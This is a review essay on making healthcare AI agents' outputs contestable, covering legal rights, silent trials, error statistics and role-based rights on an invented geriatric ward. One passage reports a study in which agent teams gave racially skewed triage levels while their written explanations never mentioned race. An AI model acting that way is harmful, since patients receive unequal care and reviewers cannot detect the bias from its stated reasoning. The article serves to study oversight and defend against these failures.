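# Contesting AI agents' outputs before they are trusted: design and evidence in healthcare

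## What it means to contest an agent's output

Contestable AI is a field of research on AI systems whose outputs people can challenge and get corrected. In healthcare, physicians, nurses, pharmacists or patients may challenge outputs ranging from diagnoses to proposals about a drug. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and passes its output to people or other agents. A multi-agent system combines the outputs of several agents with separate tasks into one recommendation. Nguyen, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Multi-Agent Algorithmic Care Systems Demand Contestability for Trustworthy AI*, write that healthcare increasingly uses multi-agent systems for complex decisions, and argue that these systems must be designed to be contestable.

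Contesting an output means challenging that particular output on stated grounds, through a procedure that can change it. A system is contestable if people can do this and get either a correction or a refusal with reasons.

An invented case helps to distinguish contesting from related ideas. Three agents already work together on a geriatric ward: one summarises each patient's record, one estimates the risk of a fall and one drafts the discharge plan. The hospital adds a fourth to review medication. An 84-year-old man comes in after two falls. His blood pressure drops when he stands, and the medication agent proposes stopping his beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. A letter from his cardiologist explains that the drug controls his irregular heart rhythm, and that his heart raced badly when another doctor stopped it a year ago. The summarising agent missed the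 letter, which is in the record as a scanned image, but the ward pharmacist has read it.

### Explaining, being present, overriding, contesting

The medication agent may well explain its proposal by citing two falls, a drop in blood pressure on standing, and a drug known to lower blood pressure. All of this is true, and the pharmacist can see from it how the agent arrived at the proposal. But the explanation leaves out the letter, because the agent never received it.

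*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues more generally against relying on explanations. It examines common explanation methods, including counterfactuals (changes in the input that would have flipped the result) and LIME (a simple approximation of how a model behaves around one case). If such a method showed that a higher standing blood pressure makes the model more likely to stop a pressure-lowering drug, a pharmacist would rightly find that odd. It would be evidence that the model errs for some patients like this one, but it would not establish that the model is wrong about this patient. The paper concludes that such explanations, even combined with sound human intuition, are insufficient grounds for overturning the decision at hand.

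A "human in the loop" usually means a reviewer, the person who examines an agent's output before it takes effect. Having a physician in this role, the safeguard many hospitals would point to, does not guarantee a careful check. A physician with forty proposals to clear before lunch can sign them all without opening the record. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to...* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024) cites a study in which both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists showed this bias when reading mammograms with AI support.

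Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, therefore asks that clinicians not only be present but have enough information and opportunity to understand the output, to intervene, and to suspend or reverse its consequences. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, recommends looking at the authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence of the person who intervenes. The physician with forty proposals has the authority and probably the competence, but lacks the capacity, which here means time. Where signing has become automatic, the ward is treating the agent's proposals as trusted outputs without anyone having decided to trust them. Trusted outputs are those that staff may act on without a person first reviewing the case.

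Suppose the physician does look at the proposal and rejects it. This is an override, in which a reviewer replaces or rejects an output. It protects the man with the irregular heartbeat, and in an emergency there may be no time for anything more. But an override requires authority, not reasons, so the physician could also reject a good proposal on a hunch. Nobody records that the summary left out a letter, so the same gap will lead to the same proposal for the next patient with a scanned letter. The pharmacist, who had the evidence, may have no power to override.

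When the pharmacist contests the proposal, she identifies the output, gives her reason (the drug treats a rhythm disorder, and stopping it has already failed once) and points to the letter. Someone must then either change the proposal or tell her why it stands. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that in law, too, the right to contest an automated decision cannot be reduced to a right to human intervention or to generic opposition to the result. Van Kolfschooten adds that asking for human intervention is not the same as asking for a different outcome.

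Contesting an output differs from complaining about it because someone has a duty to respond. Each challenge therefore takes up the time of both the person who raises it and the person who answers it. No ward could put every proposal through such a procedure, and an override is enough for an obvious mistake.

### What can serve as grounds

If contesting an output requires grounds, it matters which grounds should succeed. Freiesleben and colleagues offer definitions that fit a hospital ward, though imperfectly. Let Y be 1 if the patient would do better without the drug and 0 if he would not. Let x be the facts about him that the agent takes into account, p(x) the true probability that Y is 1 among patients with those facts, and τ the threshold above which the ward is willing to stop a drug. The decision that turns out to be right is Y. The best decision based on those facts is to stop the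 drug when p(x) > τ. The agent proposes stopping it when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability and x̃ is the recorded version of x.

A decision can go wrong at each gap between these lines, and the paper matches kinds of evidence to the gaps. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the agent's estimate for this man is 0.8.

- The low standing pressure may belong to the patient in the next bed. If the correct reading brings the estimate down to 0.5, the proposal falls. The authors call this an incorrect feature value.
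- Other models with equal empirical and theoretical support may put him at 0.6. The proposal then depends on which of several equally good models the hospital happened to buy. This is predictive multiplicity.
- A fact outside x may settle the matter. The cardiologist's letter is a fact of this sort, which the authors call neglected overruling evidence, and they rank it as the strongest ground of the three because it bears on what is true of this patient and not only on what the recorded facts suggest.

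They also distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision as correct and asks what to change to get a different one. For example, a rejected borrower uses recourse if she pays off a debt, but contests the decision if she shows that the debt was never hers.

This account is harder to apply in medicine. Freiesleben et al. work with loans and with students accused of cheating, where there is a fact to find, such as whether the borrower repays. In medicine, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient on the other treatment, so Y remains partly a matter of judgement. Freiesleben et al. also set aside disputes about the decision-maker's own principles. But a patient who would rather risk another fall than feel his heart race again is disputing the threshold τ, and a hospital can hardly dismiss his objection as out of scope.

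Contests also differ in scope. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) allows challenges to a single output, to the reasoning behind it, or to the model as a whole. The pharmacist can say that this man should keep his drug. She can object to the step from "pressure drops on standing" to "stop the drug", because it ignores the reason for the prescription. Or she can object that the agent will miss scanned letters for every patient on the ward. She can make the first objection without an explanation from the agent, though one would help her. Leofante and colleagues hold that explanations are essential for the other two.

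In their account, a contestable system must provide explanations, the challenger must give grounds, the two must be able to interact, and the system must be able to correct any faults that a challenge successfully exposes. Most software that offers explanations falls well short of the last requirement. To close this gap, they propose computing recommendations from claims that support or attack one another, so that removing a claim can change the result.

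### What changes when the agent is new

A new agent is one with no record of performance in the care setting or group of agents it joins, even if it has an excellent record elsewhere. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, point out that a fixed model has a set performance only for patients like those it learned from, and that the size and make-up of the test data affect how reliable its estimated accuracy is in routine use. A medication agent's good results with middle-aged outpatients are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a geriatric ward.

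Staff also don't yet know what mistakes the medication agent tends to make. After a year with the fall-risk agent, by contrast, nurses may know that it overrates the risk for anyone who uses a walking frame, and they discount those ratings accordingly. Plausible mistakes are especially hard to spot. Van Kolfschooten cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians had great difficulty recognising systematically biased models, even when they received image-based explanations.

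Contesting an output is harder once other agents have relied on it. After the proposal to stop the beta-blocker enters the shared record, the discharge agent may assume the patient no longer takes one and drop the heart-rate check from his follow-up. The summarising agent may list the drug as stopped. At the next review, the medication agent could then read its own earlier proposal as medical history. A physician who overrides the original proposal on the round corrects only that entry. This risk follows from how such systems pass work along, though how often it occurs on real wards is an empirical question. It matters for design because a successful contest has to reach every output that relied on the wrong one.

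Nguyen and colleagues also base their argument on how agents in a multi-agent system act as a collective decision-maker. They write that this makes trust, accountability and human oversight harder to secure, and that explainability alone is insufficient because it does not enable care partners to challenge or correct the outputs. They propose a framework that keeps people in the loop and combines structured argumentation with role-based contestation, in which physician, nurse, pharmacist and patient each have defined rights to question, correct, block or overrule. Theirs is a position paper about what such systems should have.

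Agents might also contest one another. Leofante and colleagues found that earlier writers had always assumed a human challenger, but see no reason for that restriction. An agent that checks for drug interactions and objected to the beta-blocker proposal would fit their scheme if it could give reasons for its objection.

### How the idea developed

Much of the early work on contestability focused on professionals. In 2017 Hirsch and colleagues described a system that evaluates how psychotherapists conduct their sessions. The therapists were both expert users of the tool and the people it evaluated, and the designers worried that managers might use its scores as a crude assessment. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that Hirsch's group recommended testing to improve accuracy, outputs that users can trace to their sources, training for users, and continued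 monitoring for systemic faults. *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) applies the approach to clinical decision support, the software that advises clinicians on medical decisions, and argues that contestability does more than existing laws and professional standards to keep professionals actively engaged with such systems.

Lawyers approached the subject from the perspective of the person affected by a decision. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) argued that a right to human intervention is weak if people lack the information to use it, and that the person who intervenes may introduce their own biases. Almada proposed contestability by design, which makes the means of contesting decisions a requirement at every stage of a system's life rather than an addition once the system is running.

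Ploug and Holm argued that a patient's right to contest an AI diagnosis is worth having only if the patient can contest it effectively, not just say "I disagree." They identified thirteen things a patient would need to know to do so. Two concern the types and sources of patient data the system used. Three concern bias: the training data, who labelled them, and which bias tests the system underwent. Five concern performance, including the key indicators behind the diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and the conditions that would lead to reconsideration. The last three concern the division of labour: what the AI did, what the health professionals did, and who bears responsibility.

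Ploug and Holm did not expect hospitals to give all this information to every patient. They thought most patients would be content with their clinician's explanation, and that the one duty that always applies is to tell the patient that a clinician used AI advice. However, developers and hospitals must be able to produce every item when a patient contests that advice. Ploug and Holm answered the objection that explainability reduces accuracy by saying that their list never requires a human to follow each calculation inside the model, so it rules out no type of AI. Meeting the requirements does take money and staff training. The list fits a single diagnostic system well. If a ward used four agents, someone would have to assemble much of the information four times and also record which agent relied on which.

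By 2021 the term "contestability" had spread without an agreed meaning. Lyons, Velloso and Miller analysed 65 public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which had made contestability a principle in its own right. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals, and they expected it to use the same processes that people already use to contest human decisions. Most submissions came from universities and companies, so they are poor evidence of what patients want. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) proposed reserving "contestability" for expert users who challenge a system that supports their work and "contestation" for people who challenge decisions about themselves. This split is awkward on a ward, where a pharmacist and a patient may object to the same proposal for different reasons, and a procedure that considers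 only one person's objections will miss problems. From here on, "contesting" covers both kinds of challenge.

Nearly all of this literature consists of arguments and design proposals. Researchers have seldom had practising clinicians try systems built specifically for contestability. Most of the evidence on whether clinicians catch an AI system's errors comes from studies of ordinary review, in which a clinician sees an output and accepts or changes it.

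### What the law gives a patient

The clearest legal right to contest in the European Union is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. In those two cases, Article 22(3) requires at least a right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The conditions are tighter for decisions that use health data, which generally require explicit consent or a public interest, with safeguards in place.

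Article 22 protects the man on the geriatric ward only if the decision about him counts as "solely" automated. A physician signs the proposal, so on a literal reading the article does not apply. But Van Kolfschooten points out that European data protection authorities hold that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from a competent person who can change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled in the SCHUFA case, about a company that sells credit scores to lenders, that a score can itself be a "decision". The court noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. By analogy, a ward where physicians accept nearly every proposal would be easier to bring under Article 22 than one where they often disagree. Van Kolfschooten concludes that the question remains open for medicine and probably needs an answer case by case.

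Even where the article applies, she finds the protection weak. A human becomes involved at the end, when a delayed diagnosis or a wrong dose may already have done harm. Nobody has to act on a patient's view. The right to contest does not seem to require a human to hear the challenge, and a patient who does not know how the system reached its result will struggle to challenge it. Freiesleben and colleagues are more hopeful about this last problem. They argue that EU law already entitles people to some of the evidence that would overturn a decision.

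The EU's AI Act adds little for the patient. The one individual right it gives people affected by AI, in Article 86, is a right to an explanation, and van Kolfschooten notes that it excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. Article 14, on human oversight, is more relevant to clinicians. Once the duties on high-risk systems apply, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or override its output. But Article 14 does not oblige anyone to answer the pharmacist, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not help her either, because it protects the person whom the data describe. The hospital would have to create a right to a reasoned reply in its own rules.

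## Testing a new agent while its outputs stay hidden

A hospital can build a record of how a new agent performs locally before anyone's care depends on it. In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the agent works on live cases while the hospital stores its outputs and hides them from the people giving care. *The silent trial* described the method in 2022, using a model that reads kidney ultrasounds. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) still count local evidence of performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI.

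Old records are easier to test on, but they can make an agent look better than it would be in real use. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, point out that some of the data in these records would not have been available when the model had to run. Suppose a secretary typed out the cardiologist's letter a week after the ward round. An agent tested on last year's records would read the typed version and keep the beta-blocker, but on the day of the round it would have had only the scanned image.

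### Running the trial

The hospital first chooses one version of the agent to test and keeps it unchanged. A medication agent consists of a language model, its instructions, its settings and the sources it can search, and changing any of these may change its proposals. STEP, software for running silent trials in pathology, stores the model's name and version with every run. If the vendor updates the model during the trial, the earlier results apply to a different agent, so the hospital restarts its count of cases.

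The intended use needs to be stated just as precisely, because an agent may be good at only part of the job. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary microscope slide whether a lung cancer carries a mutation in the EGFR gene. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random positive sample above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.90 on samples from the original tumour and 0.75 on samples from metastases, so they proposed using EAGLE only on samples from the original tumour.

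Next, before the first case, the hospital writes down what would count as passing, because people who have already seen the results can usually find a threshold that those results meet. The geriatric ward might require that blinded experts find the agent's proposals acceptable at least as often as the ward's own decisions, and that fewer than 1% of the proposals be seriously dangerous. The test also needs rules for stopping early, for instance after a third dangerous proposal.

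If the agent flags a lethal drug interaction that everyone on the ward has missed, whoever reads the log can hardly withhold the warning. The protocol should name the person who may alert the ward in such cases, and the analysis should report those patients separately.

The agent then runs, but its outputs have to stay hidden from the other agents as well as from staff, because a proposal that reaches the shared record can alter the discharge plan. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about drugs for irregular heart rhythm, lists what to measure at this stage, including accuracy in each subgroup, missing data, delays, calibration (whether events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time) and how often the agent is given a patient it was never meant to handle. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic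 research‐Part 4* adds stress tests with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. The equivalent on a ward would be scanned letters, or two patients with the same surname.

Comparing the stored outputs with clinicians' decisions gives a rate of agreement, which is easy to compute but is little evidence of who was right. Later outcomes are better evidence in some tasks than in others. A predicted length of stay can be checked against the actual one, but a proposal to stop a drug is harder to check because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on the other choice. Even an outcome that looks objective may depend on someone's judgement. *The silent trial* counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, and acknowledges in its limitations section that whether a patient has surgery depends partly on the surgeon and on what the patient wants.

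So experts have to judge the disagreements without knowing which option came from the agent. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* offers a usable design, although it used past visits. Ten primary care clinicians each reviewed 80 visits. For each visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders that came either from one of two models or from the care the patient had actually received, and they marked what they disagreed with and what was missing. The researchers decided beforehand to treat the sources as equivalent if they differed by no more than one such disagreement per visit.

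On the ward, the experts would see the record as it stood when the agent ran. Both options would be in the same format, because a language model's prose is easy to recognise. The experts should also judge a random sample of cases in which the agent and clinicians agreed, because both may have missed the same letter in the record.

### What silent trials have measured so far

Campanella, Croken and colleagues cite a scoping review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, cites Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), who found that studies differ widely in what they call a silent trial and how they report it, and that no formal guidance exists. The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* page announces an international effort to write consensus standards.

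EAGLE's trial, which ran at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York from May to August 2024, is among the more complete. The laboratory already uses a rapid test for EGFR mutations, but the test consumes tissue and sometimes leaves too little for full genetic sequencing. EAGLE was meant to let the laboratory skip the rapid test when its score was very low or very high. Campanella and colleagues chose three pairs of cut-offs using earlier samples, then applied them unchanged to 197 new samples, with full sequencing as the reference standard.

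EAGLE's AUC was 0.890. With the strictest cut-offs, the combined procedure would have avoided 18% of rapid tests, compared with the 25% estimated from earlier samples. Its negative results were correct in 97.1% of cases and its positive results in all cases. With the loosest cut-offs, it would have avoided 43% of rapid tests, and 96.3% of negative results and 98.4% of positive results would have been correct. These figures are close to the rapid test's 95.4% and 98.8%. EAGLE's result was ready after a median of 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test. Nobody used the predictions to treat patients, and their effect on clinical decisions and patient outcomes remains to be tested in a later trial.

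A result from one hospital also doesn't show how well a model will work elsewhere. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* tested EAGLE on 1,759 patients from another cancer centre and found an AUC of 0.83. About 40% of those slides did not come from the original tumour, so the lower figure is unsurprising. The variation by ancestry named in the paper's title is more troubling, because an overall AUC can look steady while the model performs worse for some groups.

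Other silent trials measured less. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a length-of-stay model silently on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compares the model's predictions with how long the children actually stayed, which tests the forecast but not whether anyone would plan beds better with it. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team hid a chest X-ray system's outputs, reviewed them afterwards, and used the findings to configure the system and prepare the safety case that the health service requires. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a silent study as the highest level of published evidence for SELENA+ and Medios AI, two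 products that read images of the eye.

Some studies use the name for a different procedure. Five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital tried PEACH, a chatbot that advises on patients before surgery. According to *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), they finalised each decision before asking the chatbot, then recorded whether its answer matched the senior physician's advice. This protects the patient, but the people judging the chatbot had already committed to an answer and knew which one was the machine's. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses the term "shadow-mode" for a test on 493 past admissions. The model followed a set of antibiotic guidelines more closely than the clinicians had, but the study did not measure patient outcomes.

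There is even less evidence for language-model agents. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) surveys 46 papers on language processing in emergency departments. One collected data alongside live care, 11 had clinicians or other people judge the outputs, and none reported use in an emergency department's own workflow.

### How many cases are enough

A few hundred cases will reveal a common fault. Rare, dangerous errors need more. If the agent makes a serious error with probability p on each output, independently, then the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

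p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a trial of 300 outputs has no serious errors, the upper 95% confidence bound on the serious error rate is about 1%. After such a trial, a ward that handles 10,000 proposals a year could still face up to about 100 serious errors annually.

The same equation, solved for n, gives the number of outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

| True rate of serious errors | Outputs needed |
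|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

"No serious error in 300" is a rather poor rule for passing. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 0.5% would pass 22% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 0.1% would fail 26% of the time. A longer trial distinguishes the two better but takes more expert hours.

The formula also understates the number of proposals required. It treats each proposal as independent, but thirty proposals about one patient with a misread kidney test are closer to one observation than to thirty. It also assumes that the experts recognise every serious error they see. If they recognise four in five, the required number rises from 598 to 748.

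Published tests of agents like the ward's are far smaller. In *RxReduce*, Michaels, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a patient's notes and recommends whether to continue, taper or stop a proton pump inhibitor, a common drug against stomach acid. They tested it on 43 labelled cases, six of them invented, and it classified 37 correctly (86%, with a 95% interval from about 72% to 95%). Even with no errors in 43 cases, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 6.7%. They also used the labelled cases to develop the agent and reported the best of three versions, so it may score lower on new patients. The paper is a proof of concept, and the main limitation it lists is the small number of cases. A hospital that wanted to use such an agent would still need to run its own silent trial.

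### Testing the agent together with its team

On the ward, the other agents build on the medication agent's proposals, so even if it is usually right, it can still make the combined result worse. The discussion so far leaves this out because it considers the medication agent alone.

The direct test is to run two hidden copies of the team on the same cases, one with the three existing agents and one with all four. Each copy needs its own version of the shared record so that nothing leaks into real care. Blinded experts then judge the final outputs. Suppose the ward does this for 1,000 cases and gets these (invented) results:

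| | Four agents: acceptable | Four agents: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents: acceptable | 872 | 12 |
| Three agents: not acceptable | 28 | 88 |

Adding the agent changes the verdict on 40 final outputs, 28 for the better and 12 for the worse. The share of acceptable outputs rises from 88.4% to 90.0%, a net gain of 1.6 points. McNemar's test, which is meant for paired results of this kind, uses only the cases that changed:

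(28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 256 / 40 = 6.4.

If the new agent made no net difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in twenty, and one above 6.4 about one time in ninety. So the improvement is probably real, though the 95% interval for its size runs from about 0.4 to 2.8 points.

Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so the ward should also run the unchanged team twice. If 30 verdicts differ between those two runs, most of the 40 changes may be chance variation. Over time, the hidden copies' decisions also diverge from the patient's actual treatment, because nobody acts on them. After the four-agent copy has "stopped" the beta-blocker, the next day's blood pressure still comes from a man who is taking it. A silent trial can show how an error passes from one agent to the next within a single round, but it is a poor guide to how errors build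 up over a week's stay.

### Who the twelve patients are

McNemar's test weights every changed case equally. The 28 improvements might be better-timed doses and the 12 failures might include the beta-blocker case, so someone has to read all 40 cases.

The harm may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 patients have most of their history in scanned letters, and that they account for 9 of the 12 failures but only 2 of the 28 improvements. Their results worsen by 4.7 percentage points with the new agent, while those of the other 850 patients improve by 2.7, so the ward average still rises. The trial also provides the weakest evidence about small groups, because even zero failures among 150 patients would leave an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate.

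Sorting the cases by age, sex or ethnicity will expose some of these patterns, but it cannot show whether the same patient would have received a different output if described differently, because each patient goes through the trial once. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested this directly for teams of agents. They took 120 real emergency cases from a research database and made several versions of each, with text that differed only in the patient's race. Each team consisted of five agents running the same model. The agents answered independently and then exchanged views over two rounds, after which a final step merged their answers into one decision that included a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers used five model families and four patterns of communication: everyone reads everyone, a ring, a chain, and a hub.

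When the agents answered independently, switching the label from White to Black changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Most of these changes made the Black version more urgent, from 63 of 89 with Phi-4 to 99 of 110 with Llama. After discussion, the team's final decisions were still more urgent on average for Black patients in all 20 combinations of model and communication pattern, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. A gap of 0.069 is equivalent to moving about seven patients in a hundred up one level. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the gap was at least as large after discussion as before it, and no communication pattern was safe for every model.

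Ordinary checks would have missed this racial gap, because the teams were about equally accurate for both groups and each decision looked defensible in isolation. In a separate run, two of the models wrote out their reasoning, and none of the 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed by race mentioned race. Removing racial terms from the final step's input changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the earlier agents' triage levels and test orders already reflected the difference. Telling every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

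Giving each of the five agents a different version of the same patient did help when all five read one another. The gap between agents who saw a Black patient and those who saw a White one fell by 67% to 94%. When the agents were arranged in a chain, the gap widened for three of the five models. Keeping race from every agent from the start is simpler and necessarily closes the gap, and in this experiment it barely reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues prefer giving agents different versions when working with real records, where other details can stand in for race.

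The gaps are small, and Wang and colleagues report them without significance tests. All 20 combinations also used the same 120 cases from a single emergency department, so they are not 20 independent confirmations. Wang and colleagues argue that care should depend on need and that needless urgency does harm, including unnecessary tests and admissions, even if some readers may see more urgent care for Black patients as a welcome correction. More important for the ward, the teams were uniform and no agent joined one midway. The experiment supports testing a team as a whole, but its results can't be used to predict how a different kind of agent would affect an existing team.

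Their method is easy to use in a silent trial. The ward can take the 1,000 stored cases, change one descriptor, run the whole team of agents again and compare the final outputs. It should also keep the intermediate outputs. In the hub teams, a difference in imaging that favoured men appeared during the discussion but was gone by the final decision. On a ward, another agent might already have acted on it.

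### What happens once staff can see the outputs

Hiding the outputs protects patients, but it also prevents the trial from testing how staff react to them. The trial measures how often the medication agent is wrong, but not the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct. It also cannot show whether the pharmacist will read the old letters less carefully once an agent appears to have read them for her. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a way to learn how a model behaves under local conditions, using a proxy outcome, and looks to prospective studies, especially randomised trials, for the effect on patients. A good result in a silent trial justifies showing the outputs to reviewers, the first step of a staged release.

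Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, combined the two kinds of test when it introduced AI Consult, a language-model tool that warns clinicians of possible mistakes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access and ran the tool silently for the rest, so that it could compare what clinicians did when they saw a warning with what they did when it stayed hidden. During the introductory period, observers sat with the clinicians and found that many were working on slow systems and that the tool's feedback was arriving too late, which testing before the launch had not revealed.

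## Deciding who may challenge, correct and settle

Penda's tool warned one clinician at a time. On a hospital ward, several people handle the same prescription and each may notice a different mistake, so the hospital has to decide who may do what about a wrong output. For role-based contestation, six rights cover most of what people on a ward need:

- See: read the output, the facts behind it and the state of any open contest.
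- Question: start a contest that someone has a duty to answer.
- Correct the input: change a fact in the record that the agent reads.
- Block: stop an output from taking effect for a limited time.
- Overrule: reject or replace the output.
- Settle: make the final decision when others disagree.

The table below shows who holds these rights for the medication agent on the geriatric ward. Both the ward and the allocation are invented, and another hospital could reasonably choose differently. The data steward is responsible for the accuracy of the records. The adjudicator, who decides when others disagree, is a senior geriatrician from another ward.

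| Role | See | Question | Correct the input | Block | Overrule | Settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating physician | Yes | Yes | Clinical facts | Yes | Yes, unless a contest is open | No |
| Specialist | For referred patients | Yes | Facts from own clinic | Drugs in own field | No | No |
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Own measurements | Until the pharmacist answers | No | No |
| Pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Drug history | Yes | Wrong doses, duplicate drugs | No |
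| Patient or carer | In plain language | Yes | By reporting an error | Until someone answers | May refuse a new drug | No |
| Data steward | Records and their sources | Yes | After checking the source | Outputs that rely on a faulty source | No | No |
| Adjudicator | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The nurse can block a proposal because she hands out the tablets, so she is often the last person who can stop a mistake, and a short delay usually does little harm. She cannot overrule the proposal, because replacing it takes knowledge of the whole treatment plan. Her block lapses once the pharmacist has answered, which also limits the harm if someone blocks proposals too freely.

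The physician may normally overrule the agent at once. During an open contest, she has to wait for the answer unless the patient is in immediate danger, because otherwise she could end any contest by signing.

Overruling the proposal to stop the beta-blocker changes only one entry, but if the steward corrects the input by having the cardiologist's letter typed into the record, every agent can read it from then on.

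The patient has more power to refuse a new drug than to keep an existing one because, legally, a competent adult can generally refuse a drug but cannot oblige a physician to prescribe one. The man with the irregular heartbeat could veto a new tablet, but if he objects to losing his beta-blocker, he can only delay the change until someone answers him.

### One challenge, from the nurse to the adjudicator

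The man takes his beta-blocker at 8:00 and 20:00. At 7:30 the agent proposes stopping it. The nurse mentions this to him, and he says his heart raced the last time a doctor took him off it. She has never seen the cardiologist's letter and does not know why he takes the drug, but his account is reason enough to question the proposal. At 7:45 she does so, writes down what he said and blocks the change.

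The pharmacist now has an hour to answer. Until then the existing prescription stands, but the nurse measures the patient's pulse and standing blood pressure before the morning dose and withholds it if either is below a limit the physician has set. At 8:30 the pharmacist finds the scanned letter, agrees with the nurse and keeps the block in place. The steward has the letter typed into the record by noon.

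On the morning round the physician reads the letter and still wants to stop the drug, because the man has fallen twice and another fall could break his hip. She and the pharmacist now agree on the facts but not on which risk is worse, so the contest goes to the adjudicator, who has to decide by 18:00, two hours before the next dose. The adjudicator telephones the cardiologist, asks the man which risk he would rather take, and at 15:00 decides to keep the drug at a lower dose, with pulse and standing blood pressure checked twice a day and a review after three days. She writes down her reasons, the ward reruns the discharge plan that relied on the old proposal, and the nurse gets a reply before her shift ends.

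The hours are invented, but the rule behind them is usable: each limit depends on when the patient could next come to harm. Limits are needed because a default with no deadline would become the decision. If the adjudicator misses her deadline, the contest passes to the consultant on call.

Keeping the existing prescription is safer here because stopping the drug has already harmed this man once. But when an agent proposes stopping an antibiotic because of a newly reported allergy, the ward should withhold the next dose while someone checks. The hospital therefore has to choose a default for each type of proposal before a dispute arises over a particular patient.

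*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a rule of this kind from outside medicine. Agents propose descriptions of an organisation's data, and a human steward can accept, reject or modify their arguments or add new ones. The system commits no decision until the review ends, and it stores the evidence, the arguments and the steward's interventions with the result. A hospital could keep the same records, but it would find it harder to leave a decision open during the review, because the patient is either taking the drug or not in the meantime, while a data label can stay blank for a week.

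### Three starting points for a table of rights

Ploug and Holm start from the patient. They want patients to be able to get four kinds of information, which cover much of the "see" column, at least for the patient's role. Information about the division of labour between AI and staff also matters for the other columns, because patients need to know who signed a decision to know whom to ask about it.

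Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, start from the relation between an institution and the people it makes decisions about, and define three roles. A beneficiary is someone the decision directly affects, who may appeal against it by challenging the input, the algorithm or the output. A representative is responsible for changing the algorithm and must justify what the algorithm did. A third party has authority to audit the algorithm. Appeals can lead to a change in one case, while audits can lead to a change in the whole system.

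On the ward, the man is clearly a beneficiary, and a regulator would be a third party. The nurse and the pharmacist are harder to classify because the decision does not affect them, they cannot change the algorithm, and they do not audit it. Dignum and colleagues also extend the "black box" to include the organisation that uses the algorithm, which makes a hospital's own pharmacist part of what the patient is contesting. Their scheme suits a rejected loan applicant facing a bank, but it fits a hospital less well because some of the best-informed challengers work there.

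Their account of how a contest proceeds is more useful for a ward. The representative first states the decision. The beneficiary may simply deny it, and the representative must then give a reason. The beneficiary may dispute that reason's premises or bring a stronger argument. Bare assertions are the weakest kind of argument and facts read from the system's input are generally the strongest, though a party can show that the input contains an error. The contest ends when one side has nothing strong enough to add.

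Dignum and colleagues list seven kinds of argument as examples, including factual errors, wrongly applied norms, comparison with similar cases and appeals to values. The nurse's challenge starts as a factual dispute and becomes one about values when the physician and pharmacist agree on the letter but not on the risk. Ranking arguments by strength can settle the factual dispute but gives little help with the one about values, so the ward also needs a named person to settle it and a deadline.

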